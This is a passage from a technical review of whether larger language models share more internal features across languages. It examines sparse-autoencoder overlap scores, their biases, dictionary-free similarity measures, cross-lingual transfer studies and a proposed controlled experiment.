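Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) also tested the role of training data, using somewhat larger models. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, they compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. Both have about 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each model and looked for features that represent grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense.

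They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state to detect each grammatical category in each language, such as the past tense in Turkish. Linguists had labelled the grammar of each word in the training sentences. They then estimated how much each feature influences the classifier and took the 32 most influential for each category and language.

For some pairs of languages, these sets had an overlap score of up to 0.5. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The figures were broadly similar in the two models, so an even mixture of languages does not seem necessary for shared grammatical features.

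The researchers then removed features and retested the classifiers. They called a feature multilingual if it was among the top 32 in at least two languages, which is a loose criterion. Removing all of these features in Llama-3-8B reduced average accuracy to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%. A small set of widely shared features therefore carries most of the information the classifiers use. But the classifiers are additional networks, so this result doesn't show that the model itself relies on the same features when it writes.

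To test that, they asked the model to translate between English, French, German and Turkish and held a single feature at an unnatural value as it wrote. They counted how often the translation changed, for example from the present tense to the past. One feature was often enough to cause the change and rarely disturbed other grammatical categories, but for some concepts it often failed. They chose the features by hand and tuned the strength for particular concepts and languages, and some attempts produced broken text. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote.

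The dictionary may make the languages look more alike than they are. The researchers trained their autoencoders on mostly English text, so the dictionary probably has few features for grammar that English lacks. The classifier for Turkish or Korean can use only the dictionary's features, which are more likely to be ones English needs, and whatever the dictionary missed. The researchers found that the autoencoder for Llama reconstructs other languages reasonably well, scoring 0.81 for Chinese and 0.93 for French, the same as for English. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

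Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that an English-heavy model shares so much because a model that learns one language thoroughly may form robust abstractions that other languages can then use. A model that learns many languages at once may instead start with separate abstractions and never merge them. They cite an experiment that trained small models on English and a duplicate of English treated as a second language. When data were scarce, an uneven mixture gave better results in both languages than an even one. If this explanation is right, the order and proportions of the training data matter as much as the shortage of parameters. But it doesn't fit well with BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages and still merged its abstractions.

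## Can the measures compare models of different sizes?

The studies of small models measure sharing differently from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Riemenschneider and Frank compared sets of neurons, Brinkmann and colleagues compared the features that most influence a classifier, and Lindsey and colleagues compared all the features active on a paragraph and its translation. So a low score in one study and a high score in another may reflect the same amount of sharing.

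A similar problem arises within a single study. Anthropic concluded that "shared circuitry increases with model scale" from overlap scores for two models, each of which needed its own dictionary. A gap between the scores could come from differences between the models or between the dictionaries.

### How a dictionary can change the score

Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features, and 60 of these are the same. Then 40 are active only on the English text and 40 only on the French, so 140 features are active on at least one text and the overlap score is 60/140, or 0.43. The table shows how the score changes if the researcher uses a different dictionary on the same model, assuming that unrelated texts share only the features that are active on every text.

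| Change to the dictionary | Active on both texts | Active on either text | Overlap score | Score for unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Each language-specific feature splits into three | 60 | 300 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half of the shared features split into an English and a French version | 30 | 170 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Every feature splits into three by topic | 180 | 420 | 0.43 | 0 |
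| The dictionary gains 60 features that are active on every text | 120 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The middle three rows show feature splitting. Each narrower feature counts if it is active somewhere in the paragraph. Splitting doesn't distort the score when it affects shared and language-specific features equally, so we can't tell from dictionary size alone how far off the score is.

In the last row, unrelated texts score 0.23, so some of the overlap has nothing to do with meaning. Subtracting this baseline gives 0.37, which is less than the original 0.43, and dividing that difference by the largest possible one, 1 − 0.23, gives 0.48, which is too high. The score returns to 0.43 only when the 60 features are removed before counting. A baseline also doesn't correct for splitting, because unrelated texts score zero whether or not the features have split.

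### Why larger dictionaries can separate languages

The sparsity penalty encourages a sparse autoencoder to split general features into narrower ones. Suppose the model's state for the French word "grand" is the sum of a direction for the concept "large" and a perpendicular direction for French, each of length 1. A sparse autoencoder can rebuild this state exactly with two general features, at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or with one feature for "large, in French", at a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the narrower feature if the dictionary has room for it. Covering 1,000 concepts in three languages takes 1,003 general features or 3,000 narrow ones, so a dictionary needs the general features only if it is too small to hold the narrow ones.

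On the twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", Ameisen and colleagues found some evidence that the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

They also describe a related problem called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. Their example is a feature for American cities that activates on all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. If a feature for the French word "grand" absorbed the French cases of a shared feature for "large", the shared feature would not activate on French text. The overlap score would then count it as an English feature, even though the model would still represent the concept the same way in both languages.

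### The dictionaries for Haiku and the 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues trained several dictionaries for each of the two models. The largest dictionaries differ in three ways that could affect the overlap score.

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Range of dictionary sizes | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Features active on an average token, largest dictionary | 88 | 235 |
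| Reconstruction error, largest dictionary | About 11.5% | 21.7% |

If Lindsey and colleagues used the largest dictionary for each model, Haiku's had three times as many features as the other model's, which left more room for features to split. If the extra features separate languages, Haiku's score is too low and the real gap between the models is larger than the chart shows.

The reconstruction errors suggest the opposite, because Haiku's dictionary misses almost twice as large a share of the model's activity and so may be small relative to what Haiku represents. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept usually gets its own feature only if it is common enough in the training text, and a concept that appears in several languages is more common across all of them than in any one. If a concept appears once in a million tokens and 3% of those mentions are in French, the French version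 appears about once in 33 million. A dictionary that is too small for its model will therefore tend to have a feature for the shared concept but not for its French version, which raises the score.

The effect of the number of active features is harder to predict. Haiku activates more features per token, but about eight or nine in every million features are active in each dictionary, so two texts are no more likely to activate the same features by chance in Haiku. Its additional features would raise both its score and its baseline if they respond to things that all text has in common, but would lower the score if they are faint and specific to one language.

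The published figures do not show which of these effects is strongest. In the worked example, splitting alone cuts the score by more than half, and Anthropic reported a roughly twofold difference between the two models. Splitting in the dictionary could therefore produce a difference of that size, though nothing shows that it did.

Haiku gained most on the language pairs with Chinese, but this pattern is also inconclusive. It could reflect more abstract features, or a dictionary that is too small, which would leave out more Chinese features than French ones if Chinese was rarer in the text used to train it.

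Ameisen and colleagues do give a reason, not based on counting, to believe the difference is real. They looked at features from both models and found that Haiku's often represent richer abstractions, which fits its greater capabilities. This judgement is informal and still depends on which features each dictionary found.

### Shared features that have little to do with meaning

Real models also have features like the 60 always-active ones in the worked example. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looks for features that identify a language in Llama 3.1 8B, which is difficult because many features respond to text in any language. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features for layer 18, one feature is active on 88% of all tokens, and another responds to formatted headings and punctuation. Both are shared across languages without representing an idea.

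To remove such features, Wong and colleagues collected 100 sentences in each language and made a random token sequence of similar length for each sentence. Of the features active on all 100 sentences, they deleted those also active on all the random sequences. Random tokens have no meaning and belong to no particular language, so a feature that responds to every random sequence can't be tracking either. This removed nearly all the features and usually left fewer than five per language. Those that remained were highly specific. Removing the two most active ones for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had almost no effect on other languages. English was an exception, as removing its two had little effect on any language.

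The result concerns only features that are active on every sentence, which are also the features any two paragraphs are most certain to share. It doesn't mean that nearly all shared features are empty. A feature for earthquakes, for example, could not have made the list, because few sentences mention earthquakes.

Such features also affect the language-entropy score. They can score close to 1, and because Harrasse and colleagues gave more weight to features that are active more often, a few could raise a layer's average considerably. Random sequences are a useful check because they can be used to identify the individual features to leave out, while a baseline from unrelated paragraphs gives only a total.

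### Would a second dictionary find the same features?

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random values, and two runs on the same model and data can end with different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start. They then took one dictionary and estimated how likely each of its features is to reappear in another:

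$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d^{(k)}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, and directions with superscript *(k)* belong to another of the 95 dictionaries. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so a feature counts as reappearing if some feature in the other dictionary points within about 45 degrees of it.

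The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

The unstable features tend to be rarer than the stable ones and to respond more to the surface form of the text. They are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Removing unstable features also harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even with four times as many removed.

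The instability isn't just noise, because the unstable features as a group cover much the same region of the model's internal states in every run. Each run divides that region into different directions, just as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper.

Features for particular spellings and fragments of words are also the ones most likely to be specific to a language. The main experiment used an English model, but if the pattern also holds in multilingual models, the language-specific part of an overlap score is the least reproducible part. The score could still be reliable, because it depends on how many features two texts share within one dictionary, and that number could be nearly the same in every run even if many of the features are different. Researchers can check this by training several dictionaries per model and reporting how much the score varies.

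The amount of text used to train the dictionary also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, both by the pattern each feature detects and by the direction it adds. They counted two features as the same only if both methods paired them and both cosines were above 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same strict rule. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the results depended on the type of autoencoder.

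| Training tokens | Same features as the reference, standard autoencoder | Same features, BatchTopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK autoencoders limit the number of active features directly instead of using a penalty. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, even though few individual features were the same. In one of the weaker pairs, a feature for medical words was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code. Two dictionaries can therefore describe a model's activity about equally well but contain different features. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility for any claim about individual features.

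### Five models measured in the same way

One way to reduce these problems is to build every dictionary the same way. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for five small models. Every dictionary had four times as many features as the model's state has dimensions, and used exactly 128 features for each token. They gave the models school mathematics problems in six languages and kept only those that a model solved correctly in all six. For pairs of languages, they then measured the proportion of the 128 features that were active in both at the same distance from the end of the written reasoning.

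| Model | Parameters | Features shared between two languages | States used to train each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in later layers | About 250,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4–6% | About 46,000 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% | About 59,000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 11–15%, rising to 50–62% in later layers | About 390,000 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 87–96% | About 120,000 |

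Models of similar size score anywhere from almost no sharing to almost complete sharing, while two Qwen models of different sizes score about the same. Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale.

The last column estimates the training data for each dictionary by dividing the total number of states by the number of layers studied. The two models with the least sharing also had the least data, because they solved the fewest problems in all six languages, so their scores call for some caution. Even the largest training set in the column is less than a tenth of the smallest that Ghosh and colleagues tried, although Bogdanov and Huang made many passes over each set. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma had less than either Qwen model and scored far higher. But 4–6% for Llama is hard to reconcile with the extensive sharing of grammatical features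 that Brinkmann and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. The models, texts and dictionaries all differed, so the gap could come from the models or from how sharing was measured.

### Scores that need no dictionary

Other measures compare internal states directly, which avoids splitting and unstable features. They start from the same inputs in two models, or from the same sentences in two languages. Let *X* be a table with one row for each of *n* inputs and one column for each dimension of the first model's state, and let *Y* be the same kind of table for the second model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) subtracts the average from each column and, in its simplest version, computes

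$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. It is high when inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other, and it doesn't matter which dimensions each model uses for what.

Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement asks only which inputs are close together. For each input *i*, it finds the *k* closest other inputs in each model and averages the proportion that the two lists have in common:

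$$\mathrm{mNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that model size can raise such scores even if two models have nothing in common. For CKA, the reason is width, the number of dimensions in the state. If two sets of states are independent, the numerator of the formula should ideally be zero, but with a limited number of inputs some dimensions will correlate by chance. Wider models have more pairs of dimensions in which this can happen. The baseline score for unrelated models therefore grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width and *n* is the number of inputs. For two models of equal width that use all their dimensions equally, it is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,000 inputs, two such models would score about 0.09 at a width of 100, 0.50 at 1,000 and 0.80 at 4,000. Real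 models use their dimensions unequally, which usually makes the effect smaller, but the baseline still rises with width.

Nearest-neighbour agreement avoids most of this problem because its baseline is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any model width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

Depth can inflate either measure. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs of layers, and two 80-layer models offer 6,400. Comparing more pairs tends to raise the best score by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected excess of the best chance score over the average one is at most proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 144 pairs to 6,400 raises that limit by about a third. The actual excess is smaller when neighbouring layers resemble each other.

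The same caution applies to the overlap chart for Haiku. Lining up the models by relative depth avoids having to pick the best layer, but quoting the peak of each curve means picking it anyway, and a deeper model has more layers in which to find a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one table many times, so that inputs no longer correspond, and recompute the score each time. They set a real score to zero unless it is higher than most of the shuffled scores, and rescale the remaining scores so that the maximum stays at 1. If a study reports the best match over all layers, they search for the best match again after each shuffle. They developed this method to re-examine claims that vision and language models become more alike. Lindsey and colleagues' comparison of unrelated paragraphs is similar, but it estimates the average chance overlap, not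 how high that overlap can go.

Even a well-calibrated similarity score does not show that a model uses a representation in the same way in two languages. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second set of dictionaries with an added objective that rewards similar feature activity on the same problem in different languages. This raised CKA in almost every layer of every model. They also tested whether the shared features were interchangeable by replacing their values in one language with their values in another and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. Features from the second set were more interchangeable than those from the first in all 25 layers of the Qwen models, 7 of 17 layers of Llama and none of the 16 layers of Gemma.

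### Controls for a fair comparison

A comparison of model sizes should start with models from one family that differ as little as possible except in size. Researchers should run the models on the same texts, at the same length, because Jermyn and Gurnee found that the overlap score increases as texts get longer. Researchers should also train the dictionaries on the same mixture of languages, since a dictionary trained mostly on English may lack features needed for other languages.

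It is less obvious how to match the dictionaries, because the possible rules conflict. Giving each model the same number of features makes reconstruction easier for the smaller model. Giving each the same number of features per dimension, as Bogdanov and Huang did, assumes that the number of concepts grows in proportion to width. Matching the reconstruction error would require a much larger dictionary for Haiku or a smaller one for the 18-layer model, and Ghosh and colleagues found that equal error does not guarantee equally reproducible features.

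The best solution is to report each model's score over a range of dictionary sizes. Anthropic has already trained dictionaries of several sizes for Haiku and the 18-layer model. If Haiku scored higher at every size, with similar numbers of active features per token, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the dictionaries. If which model scored higher depended on dictionary size, the existing chart would be little evidence about the effect of scale.

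Repeating the measurement with several random starts would show how large a gap could arise by chance. Excluding features that respond to random tokens would remove much of the overlap unrelated to meaning. Ameisen and colleagues also suggest dictionaries that hold both broad and narrow features, which would let researchers compare models at a chosen level of generality.

Finally, researchers need to test some of the shared features by intervening in both models. They can swap feature values between languages, with values from an unrelated problem as a control, to see whether the features have the same function in each language. In Bogdanov and Huang's study, values from the same problem in another language usually disturbed the model less than values from a different problem, but the ordinary dictionaries passed this check in only 71% of cases. The whole study took about 60 hours on a single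 graphics card, so such controls are practical at least for small open models.

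## Is model size the cause, or data, depth and training?

Developers usually give a larger model more layers, more training text and newer training methods as well. Any of these could make its features more general, so finding that a larger model shares more features doesn't show that size is the cause. Anthropic's comparison of Haiku with an 18-layer model can't separate these factors. Other researchers have changed one factor at a time, or come close to it. But the studies with the best control over size measured what the models could do rather than their features, and the studies of features covered few sizes.

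### What behaviour can reveal about features

In cross-lingual transfer, a model uses in one language what it learned in another. Shared features are an obvious way for this to happen. If a model learns from Spanish text that Lima is the capital of Peru, and stores this fact using features that are also active on French text, it should be able to name the capital when asked in French.

A model can transfer knowledge between languages without shared features for concepts. Spanish and Portuguese have many tokens in common, so knowledge attached to a word's spelling may carry over. A model that writes out its reasoning can reason in English to answer a question asked in French. And a large model may answer equally well in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each. Better transfer in a larger model is therefore only indirect evidence that the model shares more features.

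### Training the same design at many sizes

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training experiments on models of about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using text from one multilingual web collection. Some of the experiments compared bilingual models, trained on equal amounts of text in two languages, with models trained on only one language.

After reading 2*d* tokens, a bilingual model has seen as much of the language of interest as a monolingual model has after *d* tokens. If *σ* is the number of tokens that the bilingual model needs to predict that language equally well, its transfer score is

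$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{2d-\sigma}{d}$$

A score of 0 means the second language neither helped nor hurt. If the bilingual model needs only 1.5*d* tokens, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 3*d*, the score is −1. For models with 2 billion parameters, the average was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so on average a second language slowed learning. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 to 90 pairs directly and estimated the others from experiments that needed less compute. They suggest that languages with the same script help each other mainly by sharing surface-level representations and fragments of words, which is much less abstract than the sharing found in Haiku.

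The scores improved with model size. The gain was modest for languages that help each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, and the score moved closer to zero for pairs that interfere, such as English and Chinese. These results are consistent with larger models sharing more features, but also with them sharing fewer, because a model with more room can keep English and Chinese apart so that they interfere less.

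Another set of runs helps to distinguish these possibilities. Longpre and colleagues trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages in equal proportions and fitted this formula to the prediction error *L* on a single language:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters, *D* the amount of text in the language, and the other symbols are constants. The middle term is the error from limited capacity, and the last term is the error from limited data. Adding languages slightly raises the capacity error. It also slightly lowers the data error, because text in other languages partly makes up for missing text in this one.

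If a model with *N* parameters kept its *K* languages completely separate, each language would get only *N*/*K* parameters, and four times as many languages would need a model four times as large. According to the fitted formula, the model needs to be only about 1.4 times as large, with about a third less text per language. This strongly suggests that the languages share a great deal, although some of what they share may be tokens and other surface features.

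The formula does not imply that larger models share more, though. The exponent on *K* is the same at every size, so quadrupling the number of languages raises the capacity error by about 16% in small and large models alike. The absolute increase is smaller in a large model because its capacity error is smaller to begin with. The formula accounts for at least 87% of the variation in the results, so a constant degree of sharing can explain most of that variation. Letting the exponent change with model size would test more directly whether sharing grows.

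### Teaching a model something new

Anthropic suggested that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another, but its researchers did not test this by teaching the model anything. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) did so with open models in *LiveCLKTBench*. They collected documents about films, music videos and sports matches that appeared at least six months after the models' training data ended, and removed any that a model already knew about. They then trained each model further on the documents in one of five languages (English, French, Spanish, Japanese or Mandarin) and asked it multiple-choice questions in all five.

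The main measure, transfer success, is the proportion of questions a model answers correctly in another language, out of those it answers correctly in the language of the documents. Six models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored from 0.57 (OLMo-2-7B) to 0.75 (Qwen2.5-7B). Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than for the European languages, and often stronger in one direction than the other. Within each model family, larger models did better, but the gains shrank as the models grew. Size made little difference on music, where scores were already high.

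This is a much more direct test of transfer than ordinary exam questions, because the model cannot have learned the answers in the other languages beforehand. But the score also depends on how well the model learned the documents. Suppose a model can use every fact it learned, whatever the language of the question, and guesses at random among the four options on the remaining questions. Its score will still be higher if it learned more of the facts.

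| Facts learned | Correct in the documents' language | Correct in both languages | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 0.63 |
| 60% | 70% | 62.5% | 0.89 |

Both models transfer everything they know, but the model that learned less scores much lower because more of its correct answers are lucky guesses, which it seldom repeats in the other language. The invented figures in the top row are close to Gemma-2-9B's actual results on sports, where it answered 27% of questions correctly in both languages and had a transfer success of 0.62. Larger models could therefore have scored higher simply because they learned more from the documents. Gemma's transfer may still have been imperfect, because guesses in two languages are probably not independent, as a model may tend to pick the same option in both.

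### Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, propose a measure that corrects for this. They ask a model each question ten times in a source language, usually English, and ten times in each of the other languages. If *sᵢ* is the proportion of correct answers to question *i* in the source language and *tᵢ* the average proportion in the others, they find the slope *m* of the straight line through zero that best predicts *tᵢ* from *sᵢ*:

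$$m = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

With a slope of 0.8, a model answers a question correctly in other languages about 80% as often as it does in English. Knowing more answers does not by itself raise the slope. On a test of facts taken from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, OpenAI's GPT-OSS model with 120 billion parameters answered 25.4% of questions correctly in the other languages, against 18.0% for the one with 20 billion. Their slopes were almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.80.

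Google's Gemma 3 family allows a comparison of four model sizes. The table gives the slope, with accuracy in the target languages in brackets.

| Parameters | Facts from Wikipedia | School mathematics | Academic multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.48 (5%) | 0.48 (26%) | 0.58 (14%) |
| 4 billion | 0.56 (10%) | 0.83 (73%) | 0.68 (25%) |
| 12 billion | 0.64 (15%) | 0.91 (88%) | 0.72 (35%) |
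| 27 billion | 0.64 (20%) | 0.95 (93%) | 0.77 (39%) |

Transfer improves with size on all three tests, but more slowly than accuracy does. On the Wikipedia facts, accuracy quadruples while the slope rises by a third and stops rising after 12 billion parameters. The slope estimates on that test are also uncertain, and the 95% interval for the smallest model (0.35 to 0.61) overlaps the interval for the largest (0.58 to 0.70).

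More surprisingly, four small models, with roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, had slopes from 0.48 to 0.83 across the three tests, which Bajpai and colleagues summarize as the models keeping 50% to 80% of their source-language accuracy. These models look far worse on accuracy alone because they often do not know the answer in any language. The slopes fit the view that small models already share a good deal across languages and that sharing increases gradually with size.

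### Families, scripts and written reasoning

Comparing models within one family removes many differences, but a developer may still train the larger models on more text. Differences between families are also as large as those between sizes. On the Wikipedia facts, GPT-OSS-20B had a slope of 0.80 and Gemma-3-27B had one of 0.64, a gap of 0.16 that equals the gain from 1 to 27 billion parameters within Gemma 3. Bajpai and colleagues conclude that the way developers train a model probably matters more for transfer than its size.

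Bajpai and colleagues also found that the same model can transfer very differently depending on whether it reasons before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had a slope of 0.82 on the Wikipedia facts when it wrote out its reasoning first, and 0.60 when the researchers turned this off. That gap is larger than the gain across all four sizes of Gemma 3, even though Gemini's parameters did not change. At least 96% of the model's reasoning tokens were in English even when the question was not. The researchers did not see the model translate whole questions into English, but its reasoning evidently helped it transfer knowledge between languages.

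Script mattered too, but only for the Wikipedia facts, where the slope averaged over all 20 models was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different scripts. On mathematics and academic questions there was almost no difference. Bajpai and colleagues suggest that recalling a fact requires matching the names of people and places across languages, while reasoning depends more on concepts. If so, a test that consists mostly of names partly measures how well a model handles spelling. A larger model could improve on it by learning more spellings of the same name, without its other features becoming more abstract.

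### Two sizes of Qwen

Few researchers have measured features directly at several sizes within one model family. Bogdanov and Huang compared two Qwen models of the same generation, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and found that the proportion of active features that were shared was similar in both. In the last layer studied, the proportion was higher in the smaller model, at 62% against 51%.

One sign that size might matter in another way comes from their test of swapping the values of shared features between languages.

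| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in predictions per replaced feature, in thousandths | 8–46 | 5–17 |
| Cases where the most likely next token changed | 17–36% | 13–38% |

The ranges cover all the layers they studied in each model. Each replaced feature disturbed the larger model's predictions less, particularly in the earlier of these layers, so its shared features may be closer to interchangeable between languages. But the replacements changed the most likely next token about as often in both models, and the two models did not solve the same set of problems. This is weak evidence for an effect of size, and a model 2.4 times as large may be too similar to reveal one. The BLOOM models span a much wider range of sizes, and Riemenschneider and Frank saw neurons merge across languages in both the small and the large version.

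Bogdanov and Huang attribute the much larger differences between families, such as Gemma and Llama, to architecture. But except for Qwen, they tested only one model from each family, so the cause could equally be the training data or the later training that taught the models how to answer.

Among the features that languages shared most consistently, Bogdanov and Huang found ones that respond to the punctuation at the end of a sentence, to verbs that introduce the answer, and to the steps of an argument. A model could therefore share many features because it sets out its solutions in the same way in every language. A shared feature can also have different values in different languages. In one layer of Gemma, 96.5% of the active features were common to two languages, yet swapping their values changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases. This intervention was large because it replaced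 almost every active feature at once, but it should have had less effect on a model that used those features in the same way in every language.

### The same model at different ages

Another way to hold size constant is to follow one model through its training. The obstacle is that a separate dictionary for each stage would have different features, and the researcher would have to match them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoid this with a sparse crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several copies of the model at once. If *x⁽ᶜ⁾* is the internal state of copy *c* on some token, the crosscoder computes

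$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} w_i^{(c)} \cdot x^{(c)} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(c)} = a^{(c)} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{(c)}$$

Each feature *i* has a single activity *fᵢ* but a separate direction *dᵢ⁽ᶜ⁾* for each copy. The offsets *a* and *b* are fixed. If the direction is long in one copy and close to zero in another, only the first copy has the feature.

They then estimated how much each feature helped each copy choose the right verb form, as in "the man is" and not "the man are", and divided each effect by the feature's total across the copies. In a version of the English model Pythia with about a billion parameters, a feature for the word fragment "-ans" had 53% of its total effect in the copy trained on 1 billion tokens, 33% in the copy trained on 4 billion and 15% in the copy trained on 286 billion. The shares for a feature that represents names of several words rose from 8% to 15%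 to 77%.

This resembles the contrast between the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, but here the shift happened within a single small model. Not all the examples fit this pattern as well. A feature for the noun "woman" was important after 1 billion tokens, while a feature that detects prepositions, which is hardly more abstract, became important only at the end. The researchers also wrote the feature descriptions themselves, based on the texts that activated each feature most.

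Bayazit and colleagues also studied a version of BLOOM with about a billion parameters, trained on many languages, using copies saved after 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens. By 6 billion tokens, the model had become much better at choosing verb forms, though the improvement varied between languages such as English and Arabic. Its accuracy levelled off after 55 billion tokens, but its internal states kept changing until 341 billion. From the features in the three model families, the researchers conclude that features for tokens and for single languages gradually give way to more universal ones. This matches the merging of neurons that Riemenschneider and Frank observed in BLOOM.

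If training alone makes features more general, some of the gap between Haiku and the 18-layer model may come from Haiku having been trained on more text. Anthropic has not published the amount for either model. In *ATLAS*, by contrast, the transfer score at a fixed model size tended to be higher earlier in training. The two results are compatible, because that score compares a bilingual model with a monolingual one that also improves with training. A second language can help a model less as it trains on more text in the first, even if the model's features keep becoming more general.

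### Layers and mixtures

Depth is the hardest factor to separate from size, because designers nearly always increase both together. The designs in *ATLAS* are typical.

| Parameters | Layers | Length of the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 3 | 128 |
| 368 million | 18 | 1,024 |
| 662 million | 18 | 1,408 |
| 2 billion | 25 | 2,176 |
| 8.5 billion | 40 | 3,584 |

The improvement in transfer across this range could come from the additional layers. The models with 368 and 662 million parameters have the same number of layers, so comparing their scores would help separate the effect of width from that of depth. The bilingual runs included both sizes, but Longpre and colleagues report only the overall trend. The parameter count is also a poor guide to the smallest models. The 9-million-parameter model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, and its token vectors take up more than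 90% of its parameters, leaving fewer than a million for its three layers. Its weak transfer may therefore not generalize to models with a more usual balance. Size and depth also changed together in the 4-layer models of Harrasse and colleagues.

The mix of languages also matters. In *ATLAS*, the number of languages affected how well a model learned each one much more than model size or the amount of text did. But Harrasse and colleagues found that changing only the share of English made little difference to the pattern of sharing, so the number of languages and their similarity may matter more than their proportions. Models trained on different sets of languages are therefore poorly suited to testing the effect of size.

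### An experiment that would separate the causes

The ideal experiment would train every model on the same text in the same order, with one tokenizer and one mixture of languages, including languages with different scripts. It would vary the length of the internal state while keeping the number of layers fixed, then vary the number of layers while keeping the parameter count about the same. Researchers would save copies of each model during training to measure the effect of more text without extra runs. They would repeat every design with several random starts, because two runs of the same design might differ as much as two models of neighbouring sizes.

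The explanations make different predictions about how sharing would change.

| Change | Size causes sharing | Shortage of parameters causes sharing | Training causes sharing | Depth causes sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, same layers and text | Rises | Falls | No change | No change |
| More layers, same parameters and text | No change | No change | No change | Rises |
| Same model, more text | No change | Rises | Rises | No change |

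Several causes may operate at once, so the results are unlikely to fit a single explanation. Width is the most useful thing to vary, because widening a model should increase sharing if size is the cause and reduce it if a shortage of parameters is. Dufter and Schütze found that sharing fell, but they trained on too little text to show whether this holds for models trained on billions of tokens.

Researchers should compare the models both after the same number of tokens and at the same prediction error. After the same number of tokens, a larger model is usually more capable. If it shared more features at that point but not at equal error, sharing would follow capability, which is how Lindsey and colleagues cautiously described their result. If it also shared more at equal error, the additional parameters would have a separate effect.

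Instead of training dictionaries of several sizes for each model, researchers could train one crosscoder on two model sizes at once, which would avoid having to match features afterwards. But a crosscoder combines the states of both models to decide whether a feature is active, so a feature that only the larger model has would count as active on French text for the smaller model too. Researchers would have to weight each feature by the length of its direction in each model before computing the overlap.

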